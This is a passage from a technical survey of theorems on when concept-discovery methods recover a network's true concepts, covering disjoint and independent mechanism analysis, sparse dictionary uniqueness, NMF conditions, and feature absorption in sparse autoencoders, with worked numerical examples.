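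|J_g|ᵀ|J_g| is diagonal,

where |J_g| contains the absolute values of the entries. It has independent mechanisms if the effects are perpendicular to each other, so that J_gᵀJ_g is diagonal. The pixels that a component changes may differ from image to image, as they do for a moving object.

Disjoint effects are always orthogonal, but effects that change the same parts of the input can be orthogonal too. For example, moving a white horizontal bar up on a black background brightens the pixels along its top edge and darkens those along its bottom edge, an effect of (1, −1). Making the bar thicker brightens the pixels along both edges, an effect of (1, 1), which is orthogonal to the first.

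| Two components | Cosine similarity of effects | Cosine similarity of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of two separate objects | 0 | 0 |
| Height and thickness of one bar | 0 | 1 |
| Brightness of a lamp and of one object | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the lamp brightens every pixel equally and the object covers a tenth of the image. This pair meets neither condition.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the orthogonality condition. "Independent" here means that the concepts' effects on the input are not coordinated with each other, rather than that the concepts are statistically independent. In the paper's example, several microphones record several conversations at a party. Each speaker's position determines how that voice affects the recordings, and speakers don't normally coordinate their positions with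 each other or with the microphones. If the direction of each effect were independent and random, the effects would be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. For a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.01. Effects in images are not random directions, however, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together and a lamp brightens nearly all of them at once.

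Gresele and colleagues wanted to exclude false solutions to non-linear ICA, which assumes independent components and an unknown non-linear mixture. They prove that if the observed variables depend on each other, the Darmois construction from the previous section cannot have orthogonal effects everywhere, which distinguishes it from a true mixture that does. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) includes a related argument for mixtures that preserve angles. These results exclude only particular false solutions. Leemann and colleagues can exclude all of them without assuming independence, because the linear model leaves only a matrix to determine.

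### Faithful encoders

An analyst who has only the trained encoder f cannot compute J_g, but backpropagation gives the encoder's Jacobian J_f, whose K rows are the gradients of the embedding coordinates with respect to the pixels. To infer something about J_g from J_f, Leemann and colleagues assume that the encoder is faithful, meaning that it satisfies the linear model, f(g(z)) = Dz, and is "lazy". An encoder is lazy if its output stays the same under every small change to the image that is perpendicular to all the effects. With six components and 12,288 pixel values, there are 12,282 independent directions of change that must not affect the output.

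Together these conditions determine J_f. By the chain rule, the first implies

J_f J_g = D.

The second implies that each row of J_f is a weighted sum of the effects, so J_f = AJ_gᵀ for some K × K matrix A. Substituting this into the first equation gives A = D(J_gᵀJ_g)⁻¹, and therefore

J_f = D(J_gᵀJ_g)⁻¹J_gᵀ.

If the effects are orthogonal, (J_gᵀJ_g)⁻¹ is a diagonal matrix Γ. Its entries are one divided by the squared lengths of the effects. Multiplying by D⁻¹ gives

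D⁻¹J_f = ΓJ_gᵀ.

The left-hand side contains the gradients of the true component values, because D⁻¹e = z. Each gradient is therefore a rescaled copy of the component's effect, so a faithful encoder computes a component from exactly the pixels that the component changes. Leemann and colleagues call this the transfer lemma. Their statement of the lemma omits the condition that the effects are orthogonal, but their proof uses it.

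### Recovering components with disjoint effects

Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) looks for an invertible matrix M such that the rows of MJ_f are non-zero at disjoint sets of pixels. These rows are the gradients of the proposed concept scores. By the theorem, Me equals the true components up to order and scale if the generator has disjoint mechanisms, the encoder is faithful, and M meets the disjointness condition for a single image.

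For the proof, let E = MD. The scores are Me = Ez, and their gradients are

MJ_f = EΓJ_gᵀ.

Row i is a weighted sum of the effects, and the weight on component k is non-zero whenever E_ik is non-zero. No two effects share a pixel, so they cannot cancel. If two rows of E had non-zero entries in the same column k, both gradients would include the pixels of component k and so overlap. Each column of E therefore has only one non-zero entry. Since E is invertible, each row also has exactly one, so E only reorders and rescales the components. One image is enough because D is the same for all images.

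Take an image with three pixels and two components. The first component changes pixel 1, and the second changes pixels 2 and 3:

J_g = [[2, 0], [0, 1], [0, 1]], D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

The squared lengths of the effects are 4 and 2, so Γ has the diagonal entries 0.25 and 0.5, and

J_f = DΓJ_gᵀ = [[0.5, 0.5, 0.5], [0, 0.5, 0.5]].

Every column of J_f belongs to one pixel and is parallel to the encoding direction of the component that controls this pixel. The first column is parallel to (1, 0), and the other two are parallel to (1, 1). These are the columns of D. Leemann and colleagues' closed-form solution therefore selects K pixels whose columns are linearly independent and inverts the matrix of those columns. For pixels 1 and 2 this gives

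M = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0.5]]⁻¹ = [[2, −2], [0, 2]].

The gradients of the new scores are the rows of MJ_f = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1]], which are disjoint. Since MD = 2I, each score is exactly twice the true component. Using pixels 1 and 3 gives the same result. Pixels 2 and 3 do not work as a pair because their columns are parallel, so the matrix has no inverse.

The calculation did not use the distribution of the components, so it would give the same M if they were Gaussian with a correlation of 0.99.

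### Recovering components with orthogonal effects

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires only that the rows of MJ_f be perpendicular. Effects that share pixels can cancel in an inner product, so one image no longer determines M. The proof therefore requires a second image.

For two images a and b, let Σ_a and Σ_b be the matrices of inner products between the rows of MJ_f, and suppose that M makes both of them diagonal. With E = MD as before, the transfer lemma gives

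Σ_a = EΓ_aEᵀ and Σ_b = EΓ_bEᵀ.

Define Q = Σ_a^{−1/2}EΓ_a^{1/2}. Then

QQᵀ = Σ_a^{−1/2}(EΓ_aEᵀ)Σ_a^{−1/2} = I,

so Q is orthonormal. Multiplying its definition by Σ_a^{1/2} on the left and by Γ_a^{−1/2} on the right gives

E = Σ_a^{1/2}QΓ_a^{−1/2}.

(The published proof has the signs of both exponents reversed in this line, but its conclusion is still correct.) Every orthonormal Q is compatible with the first image, so E could still mix the components. Substituting E into the equation for the second image gives

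Σ_bΣ_a⁻¹ = Q(Γ_bΓ_a⁻¹)Qᵀ.

Every matrix in this equation except Q is diagonal. If the diagonal entries of Σ_bΣ_a⁻¹ are all different, the eigenvector argument from the PCA proof shows that Q only reorders components and flips their signs. E therefore only reorders and rescales the components.

Leemann and colleagues call this requirement non-equal magnitude ratios (NEMR). Each entry of Σ_a is the squared length of one score's gradient in image a. Each concept's gradient length must change by a different factor from one image to the other.

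Leemann and colleagues illustrate the need for this condition with a sky divided into a "left sky" and a "right sky". Suppose each half is one pixel, the effects are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder stores each component in its own coordinate. The scores z₁ and z₂ have perpendicular gradients. But so do z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, whose gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1). IMA cannot tell left and right brightness from overall brightness and the contrast between the sides. (The paper's own alternative is an upper and a lower sky, which is only a loose illustration, since no mixture of left and right brightness changes the upper half alone.)

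In a second image, the left component has twice the effect, (2, 0), while the right one still has the effect (0, 1). By the transfer lemma, the gradients of z₁ and z₂ become (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), which are still perpendicular. The gradients of the sum and difference become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with an inner product of −0.75, so IMA can reject this alternative. If both effects had doubled, the inner product would still be zero and the ambiguity would remain. DMA can reject the alternative using the first image alone, because the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) overlap at both pixels.

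NEMR fails for any linear generator, because each concept then has the same effect in every image. IMA therefore needs a non-linear generator and an encoder that undoes the non-linearity, so that e = Dz still holds.

This case also has a closed-form solution. When the effects are orthogonal, J_fJ_fᵀ = DΓDᵀ, which has the same form as the covariance matrix of embeddings with uncorrelated components. Jointly diagonalising this matrix for two images therefore gives D.

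### Combining the gradients of many images

The closed-form solutions use the gradients of one or two images and assume that these are exact. For trained networks, Leemann and colleagues instead minimise a loss over many images:

L(M) = average of ‖UUᵀ − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. To obtain U, they compute MJ_f for an image, take the absolute value of each entry and rescale each row to length one. An off-diagonal entry of UUᵀ is then the cosine similarity between the absolute gradients of two concept scores. The diagonal entries are always 1, so the loss adds up the squared similarities of all pairs. The loss for IMA is the same except that it keeps the signs.

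The algorithm computes the Jacobians once, starts with M equal to the identity matrix, and adjusts M by gradient descent. In Leemann and colleagues' main experiments, 20,000 steps of DMA took about 19 minutes, compared with about 5 minutes for PCA or ICA. They report that DMA takes roughly as long as PCA or ICA when run for 8,000 steps. They also found the IMA loss harder to minimise than the DMA loss.

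Any attribution method can replace plain gradients if mixing the embedding coordinates mixes their attributions in the same way. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image, meet this requirement, as do smoothed gradients, which average it over noisy copies of the image. Neither was clearly better than plain gradients.

### Light, shadows and occlusion

Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy their conditions exactly, and that the quality of the results depends on how badly an image violates them. Disjointness fits best when the concepts are the brightness of separate objects or body parts, and less well when they are several properties of one object. For example, changing the size of a ball alters the pixels along its edge, which also depend on its colour. If the ball casts a shadow, moving it changes pixels that also depend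 on the floor colour.

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) relies on a similar condition for whole objects. According to the paper, the condition fails where a pixel depends on more than one object, as on the border between an object and the one it hides, or on reflective or translucent surfaces.

The lamp from the table above is an example of such a case. Let z₁ be the brightness of the lamp, which affects every pixel, and z₂ the object's own brightness. The background pixels depend on z₁, and the object's pixels depend on z₁ + z₂. With a faithful encoder, DMA returns scores proportional to z₁ and z₁ + z₂. Their gradients cover the background and the object respectively, so they are disjoint and the loss is zero. But the second score measures how bright the object appears in the image rather than its own brightness. An explanation based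 on these scores would therefore attribute a change in lighting partly to a change in the object.

The mistake is undetectable from the images, because a generator whose components really were background brightness and apparent object brightness would produce the same images, and those components would affect disjoint regions. DMA selects the description of the images in which each region has its own component, which is correct only if the generator works that way.

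### How the encoder responds to changes outside the data

Leemann and colleagues defend the laziness condition by pointing out that the gradients of trained networks are known to highlight relevant parts of the input, though noisily. This is weaker than the theorems require. Training shapes the embeddings of images that resemble the training data, but J_f also describes how the encoder responds to changes that never occur in that data.

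In the three-pixel example, pixels 2 and 3 always have the same value, z₂, and pixel 1 has the value 2z₁. Consider two encoders:

| Encoder | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pixel 1 + ½ pixel 2 + ½ pixel 3 | ½ pixel 2 + ½ pixel 3 | (2z₁ + z₂, z₂) |
| B | pixel 1 + pixel 2 | pixel 3 | (2z₁ + z₂, z₂) |

Encoders A and B assign the same embedding to every image the generator can produce. Encoder A is faithful, and DMA recovers both components from it. Encoder B is not faithful, because its output changes when the values of pixels 2 and 3 diverge. The gradients of its two coordinates are already disjoint, so DMA leaves the coordinates unchanged and returns 2z₁ + z₂ as a concept. The loss is zero for both encoders. An analyst therefore cannot verify that an encoder is faithful from a low loss or from the embeddings.

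Real classifiers respond to many input changes that no component causes. Adversarial examples are an extreme case, where a change too small for a person to notice alters the predicted class. Leemann and colleagues examined the problem by adding random noise to the exact gradients of synthetic images. Recovery declined as the noise increased, and IMA did slightly worse than DMA at each noise level. Such random errors partly cancel when the algorithm averages over many images. But a network that consistently reacts to a certain texture makes the same error in every image, and averaging does not remove it.

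With an autoencoder, an analyst can avoid the laziness condition by using the decoder h. If h rebuilds the images exactly, then h(Dz) = g(z), and the chain rule gives J_hD = J_g, whether or not the encoder is lazy. The analyst could then look for a matrix M such that the columns of J_hM⁻¹ are disjoint, and the argument from the DMA proof would show that MD only reorders and rescales the components. Encoders A and B above would have the same decoder, so this method would give the same answer for both. A classifier has no decoder, so the method does not help with the networks that analysts most often want to explain.

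### Text and the number of components

A text consists of separate words rather than pixel values that change smoothly with a component, so the generator has no Jacobian in the ordinary sense. An analyst could compute gradients with respect to the word vectors inside a language model, but disjointness would still be implausible, because translating a sentence from English into French changes nearly every word, including those that express its topic or tone. Leemann and colleagues recommend DMA for images and suggest that IMA may also suit other kinds of data. Sound recordings, as in the party example, are one candidate.

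Both theorems also assume that the embedding has as many coordinates as there are components and that M is square. If an analyst asks for fewer concepts than there are components, disjointness no longer determines a unique set of concepts. For example, when four components have disjoint effects, the scores z₁ and z₂ have disjoint gradients and zero loss, but so do the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₃ + z₄. This matters for the bird photographs, where Leemann and colleagues looked for 30 concepts in an embedding with 512 coordinates.

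Asking for too many concepts would be easier to notice if the gradients were exact, because the loss would then stay above zero. The gradients of all scores lie in the K-dimensional space that the effects span, and this space cannot contain more than K non-zero gradients with disjoint pixels. With noisy gradients, the loss is above zero even for the right number of concepts, so an analyst would have to look for a sudden increase as the number grows.

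### Related guarantees for models trained from scratch

Other researchers have proved similar theorems for models that learn components during training. Their methods do not apply directly to an existing classifier, but their theorems show how far the conditions on the generator can be relaxed.

Brady and colleagues describe each object by a group of components, called a slot, and assume that each pixel depends on at most one slot. This is the disjointness condition applied to objects, so an object's size and colour may affect the same pixels. They also assume that no object splits into parts that share no information, since a slot could otherwise contain two objects. Under these assumptions, if an encoder and decoder reconstruct the images exactly and the decoder satisfies the same pixel condition, they recover each slot up to an invertible function. The slots may depend on each other in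 any way, but the components within a slot can remain mixed.

This theorem also requires the model to have as many coordinates as components. Brady and colleagues tested three existing object-based models that had more coordinates than components, using images of simple shapes. Models that rebuilt the images well and kept the slots' pixels separate generally recovered the objects better. They also seemed to use their spare coordinates to store information about other objects.

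A weaker condition lets several slots affect the same pixel, as long as the pixel's value is the sum of their contributions. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* that such a decoder also recovers the slots, provided the contributions are sufficiently non-linear. If they were all linear, any invertible matrix could mix the slots, as in the original problem of concept discovery. The contributions in the lamp example are additive but linear, so this theorem would not separate the lamp from the object either.

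Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorem on images of two balls at different heights, leaving out all images with both balls in the upper half, which made the heights statistically dependent. The average rank correlation between learned and true heights was 0.92 with an additive decoder and 0.71 with an unrestricted one, although both rebuilt the images accurately. The additive decoder could also generate the missing images. However, additive decoders cannot represent one object hiding another. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) gives further conditions under which a model that recovers the slots in its training images also recovers them in new combinations of objects.

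*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) treats both conditions as cases of the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. It measures the complexity, or order, of an interaction by the derivatives of the generator. If two slots never affect the same pixel, the order of their interaction is zero. If their contributions to a pixel add up, the order is at most one, because the second derivative with respect to both slots is zero. At order two, one slot can change how strongly the other affects a pixel, as when the light from a lamp multiplies the brightness of a surface.

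Their theorem recovers the slots if the interactions between slots have at most order n and no slot can be split into parts whose interactions also stay within order n. They prove this for n up to 2 and expect it to hold for larger n. The theorem can allow reflections and some lighting effects, but it then requires more complex interactions within each slot. If a slot has a single component, the derivative of order n + 1 with respect to that component must be non-zero. For n = 1 this excludes linear effects, and for n = 2 it also excludes quadratic ones.

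## Theorems that rely on sparse or non-negative concept scores

Most of the guarantees so far need at least as many embedding coordinates as concepts, because they depend on inverting the mixing matrix D in e = Dz. A sparse autoencoder usually has several times more atoms than coordinates, so D has no inverse and infinitely many codes z produce the same embedding. But if only a few concepts are active in each input, we can rule out nearly all of these codes because they have too many non-zero scores.

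An embedding may have several sparse codes even when we know the dictionary. If we also have to learn the dictionary, several dictionaries may reconstruct the same embeddings. A theorem showing that the codes are unique does not automatically show that the dictionary is unique, or vice versa.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero scores, produce the same embedding. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the codes differ, some set of at most 2k atoms is therefore linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that codes with k active atoms are unique if the spark is greater than 2k.

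Four atoms in a plane have a spark of 3 if no two are parallel. Codes with one active atom are then unique, but codes with two are not. In d dimensions any d + 1 atoms are linearly dependent, so the condition never allows more than d/2 active atoms. Randomly chosen atoms reach this limit, which is 384 for an embedding with 768 coordinates. However, the condition applies only to exact embeddings. If some atoms are nearly dependent, a tiny error in the embedding can change its code completely. The spark is also intractable to compute for large dictionaries.

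The coherence μ is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, and it gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose that a weighted sum of s atoms of length one is zero, and that atom i has the largest weight in absolute value, |cᵢ|. Taking the inner product of the sum with atom i gives

|cᵢ| ≤ (s − 1) μ |cᵢ|,

so s is at least 1 + 1/μ. Codes are therefore unique if 2k is less than 1 + 1/μ, or

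k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

This bound is strict because m atoms cannot all be nearly perpendicular in d dimensions when m is much larger than d. Their coherence satisfies

μ² ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

With 768 dimensions and 3,072 atoms, μ is at least about 0.031, so the bound guarantees unique codes for at most 16 active atoms. If the atoms point in random directions, the two most similar ones typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.19, and the bound guarantees unique codes for only up to three active atoms.

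Sparse codes can often be recovered well beyond this bound. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic embeddings of this size from random atoms, with 60 active atoms on average. Even standard sparse autoencoders found most of the dictionary. The coherence bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every pair of active atoms is as similar as the most similar pair in the dictionary.

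### Restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property considers whole sets of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero entries. Any 2k atoms then behave almost like perpendicular vectors. If δ is less than 1, Dz can be zero only when z is zero, so codes with k active atoms are unique. The lower half of the condition also limits the effect of errors. If two codes produce embeddings a distance r apart, the codes themselves differ by at most r/√(1 − δ). With δ = 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the embedding changes the code by at most 0.14.

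For random atoms, restricted isometry allows a number of active concepts that grows almost in proportion to the number of coordinates d, whereas the number allowed by the coherence bound grows only with the square root of d. For a fixed number of active concepts, the required d grows only with the logarithm of the number of atoms, so an embedding with a few thousand coordinates could hold far more concepts than coordinates.

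The property is hard to check for a particular dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms.

### Unique dictionaries

If the dictionary is unknown, we have to infer it from the embeddings. Inputs with the same active concepts have embeddings in the same subspace, and the intersections of these subspaces can reveal the atoms.

In one example, a four-dimensional embedding space encodes five concepts, two of which are active in each input. Four of the encoding directions are the coordinate axes, and the fifth is (½, ½, ½, ½). Any four of the directions are linearly independent, so the spark is 5 and the codes are unique. The embeddings lie on ten planes, one for each pair of concepts. The plane of concepts 1 and 2 meets the plane of concepts 1 and 3 along the first axis, but meets the plane of concepts 3 and 4 only at the origin. If there are enough embeddings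 to recognise the ten planes, their intersections give all five directions. Joshi and colleagues used the same geometry for differences between embeddings.

Earlier theorems of this kind compare only dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same number of active atoms. Peng and colleagues allow both numbers to vary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose the true dictionary has M atoms, at most K of them active in any input. The scores are non-negative, and the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the isometry condition. Every set of K atoms must also occur together, with scores that vary in all K dimensions. For any other dictionary that meets the isometry condition and rebuilds the embeddings exactly, Peng and colleagues prove the following:

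- It cannot use fewer than K active atoms.
- If it has fewer than M atoms, it needs at least 2K active atoms for some inputs.
- If it has M atoms and uses at most K, it is the true dictionary in a different order.

For the case with fewer atoms, the proof links every true atom to the atoms that rebuild it in the other dictionary. If the other dictionary never uses 2K active atoms, each true atom can be matched with a different one of its linked atoms, so the other dictionary cannot be smaller. A further theorem gives a stronger bound for almost every choice of true atoms. An exact dictionary with M′ atoms, where M′ is greater than d, needs at least

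1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

active atoms. If 100,000 concepts share 3,072 coordinates, leaving out a tenth of the atoms would require at least 309 active ones.

The requirement that every set of K atoms occur is very strong. For example, no real text is about a labrador without being about a dog, so a set that includes "labrador" but not "dog" never occurs. The theorem also doesn't rule out other dictionaries that have at least M atoms and use more than K of them at a time. This matters because analysts choose an autoencoder's sparsity without knowing K, and may let it use more than K atoms.

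### When NMF has one solution

Non-negative scores can make a factorisation unique even if they are not sparse. Recall that any invertible matrix R turns one factorisation into another, E = ZV = (ZR⁻¹)(RV). NMF permits R only if both new factors are non-negative. Two conditions are enough to exclude every R that mixes concepts:

- Each concept appears alone in at least one input.
- Each atom has a coordinate in which all the other atoms are zero.

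By the second condition, for each atom k, V has a column whose only positive entry belongs to k. Multiplying this column by R gives a positive multiple of column k of R, so every entry of R must be non-negative. The same argument, applied to the inputs with a single concept, shows that R⁻¹ is non-negative. A non-negative matrix with a non-negative inverse can only reorder and rescale the concepts, so they are otherwise unique.

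Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, calls data "separable" if each feature is active alone at least once. Donoho and Stodden introduced conditions of this type in 2003. Separability in this sense does not guarantee that NMF recovers the true atoms. Suppose the true atoms are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the embeddings are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Each concept appears alone, but NMF could also return the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), which reconstruct all three embeddings exactly.

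Archetypal analysis excludes this second solution because it requires every atom to be a weighted average of actual embeddings, and (1, 0) is not. This requirement makes the dictionary unique if each concept appears alone in at least one embedding and no atom is a non-negative combination of the others. The embeddings then lie in a cone whose edges point along the atoms.

A cone can have more edges than dimensions, so this argument also works when concepts outnumber coordinates. Take four concepts in three dimensions with the encoding directions

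(0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

If each of the four concept directions appears alone in some input, the dictionary is unique. But the embedding (1, 1, 2) is both the sum of the first and last directions and the sum of the middle two, so an analyst who knew every direction still couldn't tell which two concepts are present.

An analyst can check the two NMF conditions on the factorisation that the algorithm returns. If that factorisation is exact and meets both conditions, no other exact non-negative factorisation has the same number of atoms. CRAFT uses image crops, which makes the first condition more plausible because a small crop may well show only sky or only grass. The second condition is harder to meet because a network may spread each concept over many coordinates.

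### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders can share a dictionary and the same reconstruction error while using different active atoms. Their proof constructs a dictionary with two pairs of atoms in one plane. In two dimensions the atoms could be

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).

With two active atoms, the embedding (3, 3) can be written as the sum of the first two atoms, each scaled by 3, or the sum of the last two, each scaled by 2.24. One encoder could always use the first pair and another always the second. Their dictionaries would match perfectly, even though the two encoders never activate the same atom. An L1 penalty would favour the last two atoms here, since their scores add up to 4.47 instead of 6, but a TopK autoencoder's objective does not favour either pair.

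The construction is artificial, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that sparse coding researchers already knew the result. But the construction does show that testing consistency requires comparing codes as well as dictionaries.

To guarantee that the codes agree, Nelson and colleagues use a weaker form of restricted isometry. The isometry condition must hold for the combined set of atoms active in any two inputs that actually occur, rather than for every possible set of atoms. Concepts must also occur in varied combinations. For every atom, there must be two inputs that have only that atom in common. For any two atoms, there must be two inputs, one containing each atom, that have no active atoms in common. Finally, the scores for each set of active atoms must vary continuously in all k dimensions.

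If two independently trained autoencoders meet these conditions and rebuild every embedding accurately enough, their dictionaries and codes agree approximately, up to order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero with the reconstruction error. The proof again intersects subspaces. It shows that each set of active atoms in one autoencoder corresponds to a set in the other that spans nearly the same subspace. When two sets share one atom, so do their counterparts. (While translating the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, the researchers found that their original condition on the scores was too weak, and replaced it with the one above.)

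The theorem's accuracy requirement is strict. For k = 40 and embeddings of length one, the error must be below 0.01 for every input, even if the atoms are perpendicular. The autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model from 2023, had mean squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, but it suggests which changes might help.

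Their modified autoencoder, iSAE, makes two such changes to the TopK design. One allows negative scores, so the dictionary no longer needs pairs of opposite atoms, which violate the isometry condition. Dorrell explains how such pairs arise when the data vary along a single dimension. The best non-negative code then uses one atom if the variable is at its minimum in more than half of the inputs, and two opposite atoms otherwise.

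The other change is a penalty on similar atoms. For each input, it sums the squared cosine similarities between the 2k atoms with the largest provisional scores, which are the atoms the encoder is most likely to confuse. The penalty takes little compute and allows atoms that rarely have large scores on the same input to point in similar directions.

A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the encoder. In the example with five concepts in four dimensions, the dot product with (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the correct score for concept 1 when concept 2 is also active. When concept 5 is active instead, the right vector is (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓), which is perpendicular to (½, ½, ½, ½). No single vector works for concept 1 whichever of the other four concepts is active, because it would have to be perpendicular to all four of their atoms, which span the whole space. iSAE-ME instead computes the scores in five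 rounds, each correcting for the atoms that were active in the previous round. This encoder made independent runs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data, but not on the activations of real networks.

### Common concepts first

Nobody knows how many concepts a large network encodes, and a dictionary will often have too few atoms for all of them. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with m atoms still recovers the concepts that occur most often, provided that the remaining ones are rare enough. They call this theorem the recovery principle and illustrate it with a person with a limited vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which requires both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

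Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which concept i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the m most common. The dictionary recovers concept i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C does not depend on the number of atoms or concepts. Recovery here means that one learned atom points in nearly the same direction as the true one and is active on nearly the same inputs. The dictionary does not have to be the best possible, as long as its squared error is within a constant factor of the minimum.

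For example, suppose a concept's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common concept is a hundredth as frequent as the first. For m = 10,000, T(m) is about 1/10,000 of the most common concept's frequency. If C were 1, the theorem would guarantee the 100 most common concepts. With a million atoms it would guarantee 1,000, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary shrinks as the dictionary grows.

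Following the constants through the published proof gives C a value above 10³⁰⁰⁰ for K = 32, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any undersized dictionary we could train in practice. Peng and colleagues write that their bound is probably not tight, and their simulated autoencoders recovered far more concepts than it guarantees. The theorem does suggest the order in which concepts should appear, and the researchers used this to make three predictions, which they tested on text embeddings.

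The theorem assumes that each input has exactly K active concepts and that the learned dictionary is limited to the same number. Whenever one concept is active, every other concept must have some minimum chance of being inactive. The theorem also considers only dictionaries that satisfy the lower half of the isometry condition, which ordinary training does not enforce.

### When one concept implies another

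Every labrador is a dog, so an input with the concept "labrador" always contains "dog" as well. Let the encoding directions of "dog" and "labrador" be p and c, perpendicular and of length one, and let each concept have a score of 1 when it is present. The true dictionary needs one active atom for other dogs and two for labradors. Now replace c with an atom that merges the two directions:

| Dictionary | Scores for other dogs | Scores for labradors | Active atoms for labradors | Sum of scores for labradors |
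|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every embedding perfectly with the same number of atoms. The merged one is sparser, whether we count active atoms or add up their scores, so a method that optimizes for sparsity will select it. In the merged dictionary, the atom p is active for every dog except labradors.

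Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific atom has absorbed part of the general one. In an example from language models, an atom for words that start with S stays inactive for the word "short", which has its own atom. An analyst who labels p "dog" could wrongly conclude that the network does not treat labradors as dogs.

If every breed has its own merged atom, p is no longer needed for any input, and the dictionary can drop it. This is called feature splitting. For example, Anthropic researchers found that a small autoencoder had one atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had separate atoms for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ASCII text (plain unaccented characters).

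The example assumes that the two scores are always equal, but an L1 penalty rewards merging even when they vary. Let a labrador have the score a for "dog" and b for "labrador". For any small positive number λ,

ap + bc = (a − λb)p + b(c + λp).

The right-hand side replaces c with an atom that contains a little of p. The scores add up to a + b on the left and, once we rescale the new atom to length one, to a − λb + b‖c + λp‖ on the right. The second sum is smaller because c + λp is shorter than 1 + λ unless p and c are parallel. The new scores are non-negative as long as λb is at most a for every labrador, and in a finite data set we can always choose λ small enough.

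Dorrell reaches the same conclusion from a general condition on dictionaries that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. In such a dictionary, no atom is active only when another atom is active, whatever the angle between them. He found no violations among 14 million pairs of atoms in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2. Some pairs violated the condition on code or on French or German text, which differed from the training data. Therefore, if an autoencoder with an L1 penalty has no atoms for general concepts, this is not evidence that the network lacks those concepts.

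A larger dictionary makes the problem worse under this objective. Whenever two atoms reconstruct an embedding, a single atom pointing at that embedding would do so with a smaller total score. With unlimited atoms, the best dictionary has one for every embedding direction, so splitting continues as the dictionary grows.

Peng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about larger dictionaries. In their hierarchical version of the recovery principle, each family has one general concept and two specific ones. Whenever a family occurs, the general concept and exactly one specific concept are active. If the family is common enough, the dictionary contains an atom for each of the three concepts, and each atom is active on nearly the same inputs as its concept.

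The two results differ because they concern different objectives. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active atoms to the true number K, so a smaller sum of scores brings no advantage. They also assume that the scores of active concepts can take any combination of values between 0 and 1, so a fixed mixture such as (p + c)/√2 fits only the labradors whose two scores are equal. Because the theorem requires approximate isometry, it excludes dictionaries with many nearly parallel atoms, such as one for every embedding. The theorem's constant is as large as before, so the result shows what could happen in a large dictionary but not how large is enough.

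In their account, the number of atoms available to a family determines which atoms the autoencoder learns:

- With one atom, it learns a mixture that is active for the whole family.
- With two, it learns one merged atom for each specific concept, and the general concept disappears.
- With three, the general concept returns and the specific concepts have atoms of their own.

Setting the limit on active atoms too low also causes merging, however large the dictionary is. Chanin and colleagues found that a wrong limit makes the learned atoms more similar to each other, and suggested using the angles between atoms to choose the limit. Two merged atoms, (p + c₁)/√2 and (p + c₂)/√2, have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular. For atoms that respond to words with different prefixes starting with "a", Peng and colleagues report a median similarity of 0.144 in a dictionary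 with 32,768 atoms and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active atoms, so we cannot attribute the change to its size alone.

Even if the theorem applies, it does not determine the directions of the specific concepts. We can turn the previous equation around:

ap + bc = (a + λb)p + b(c − λp).

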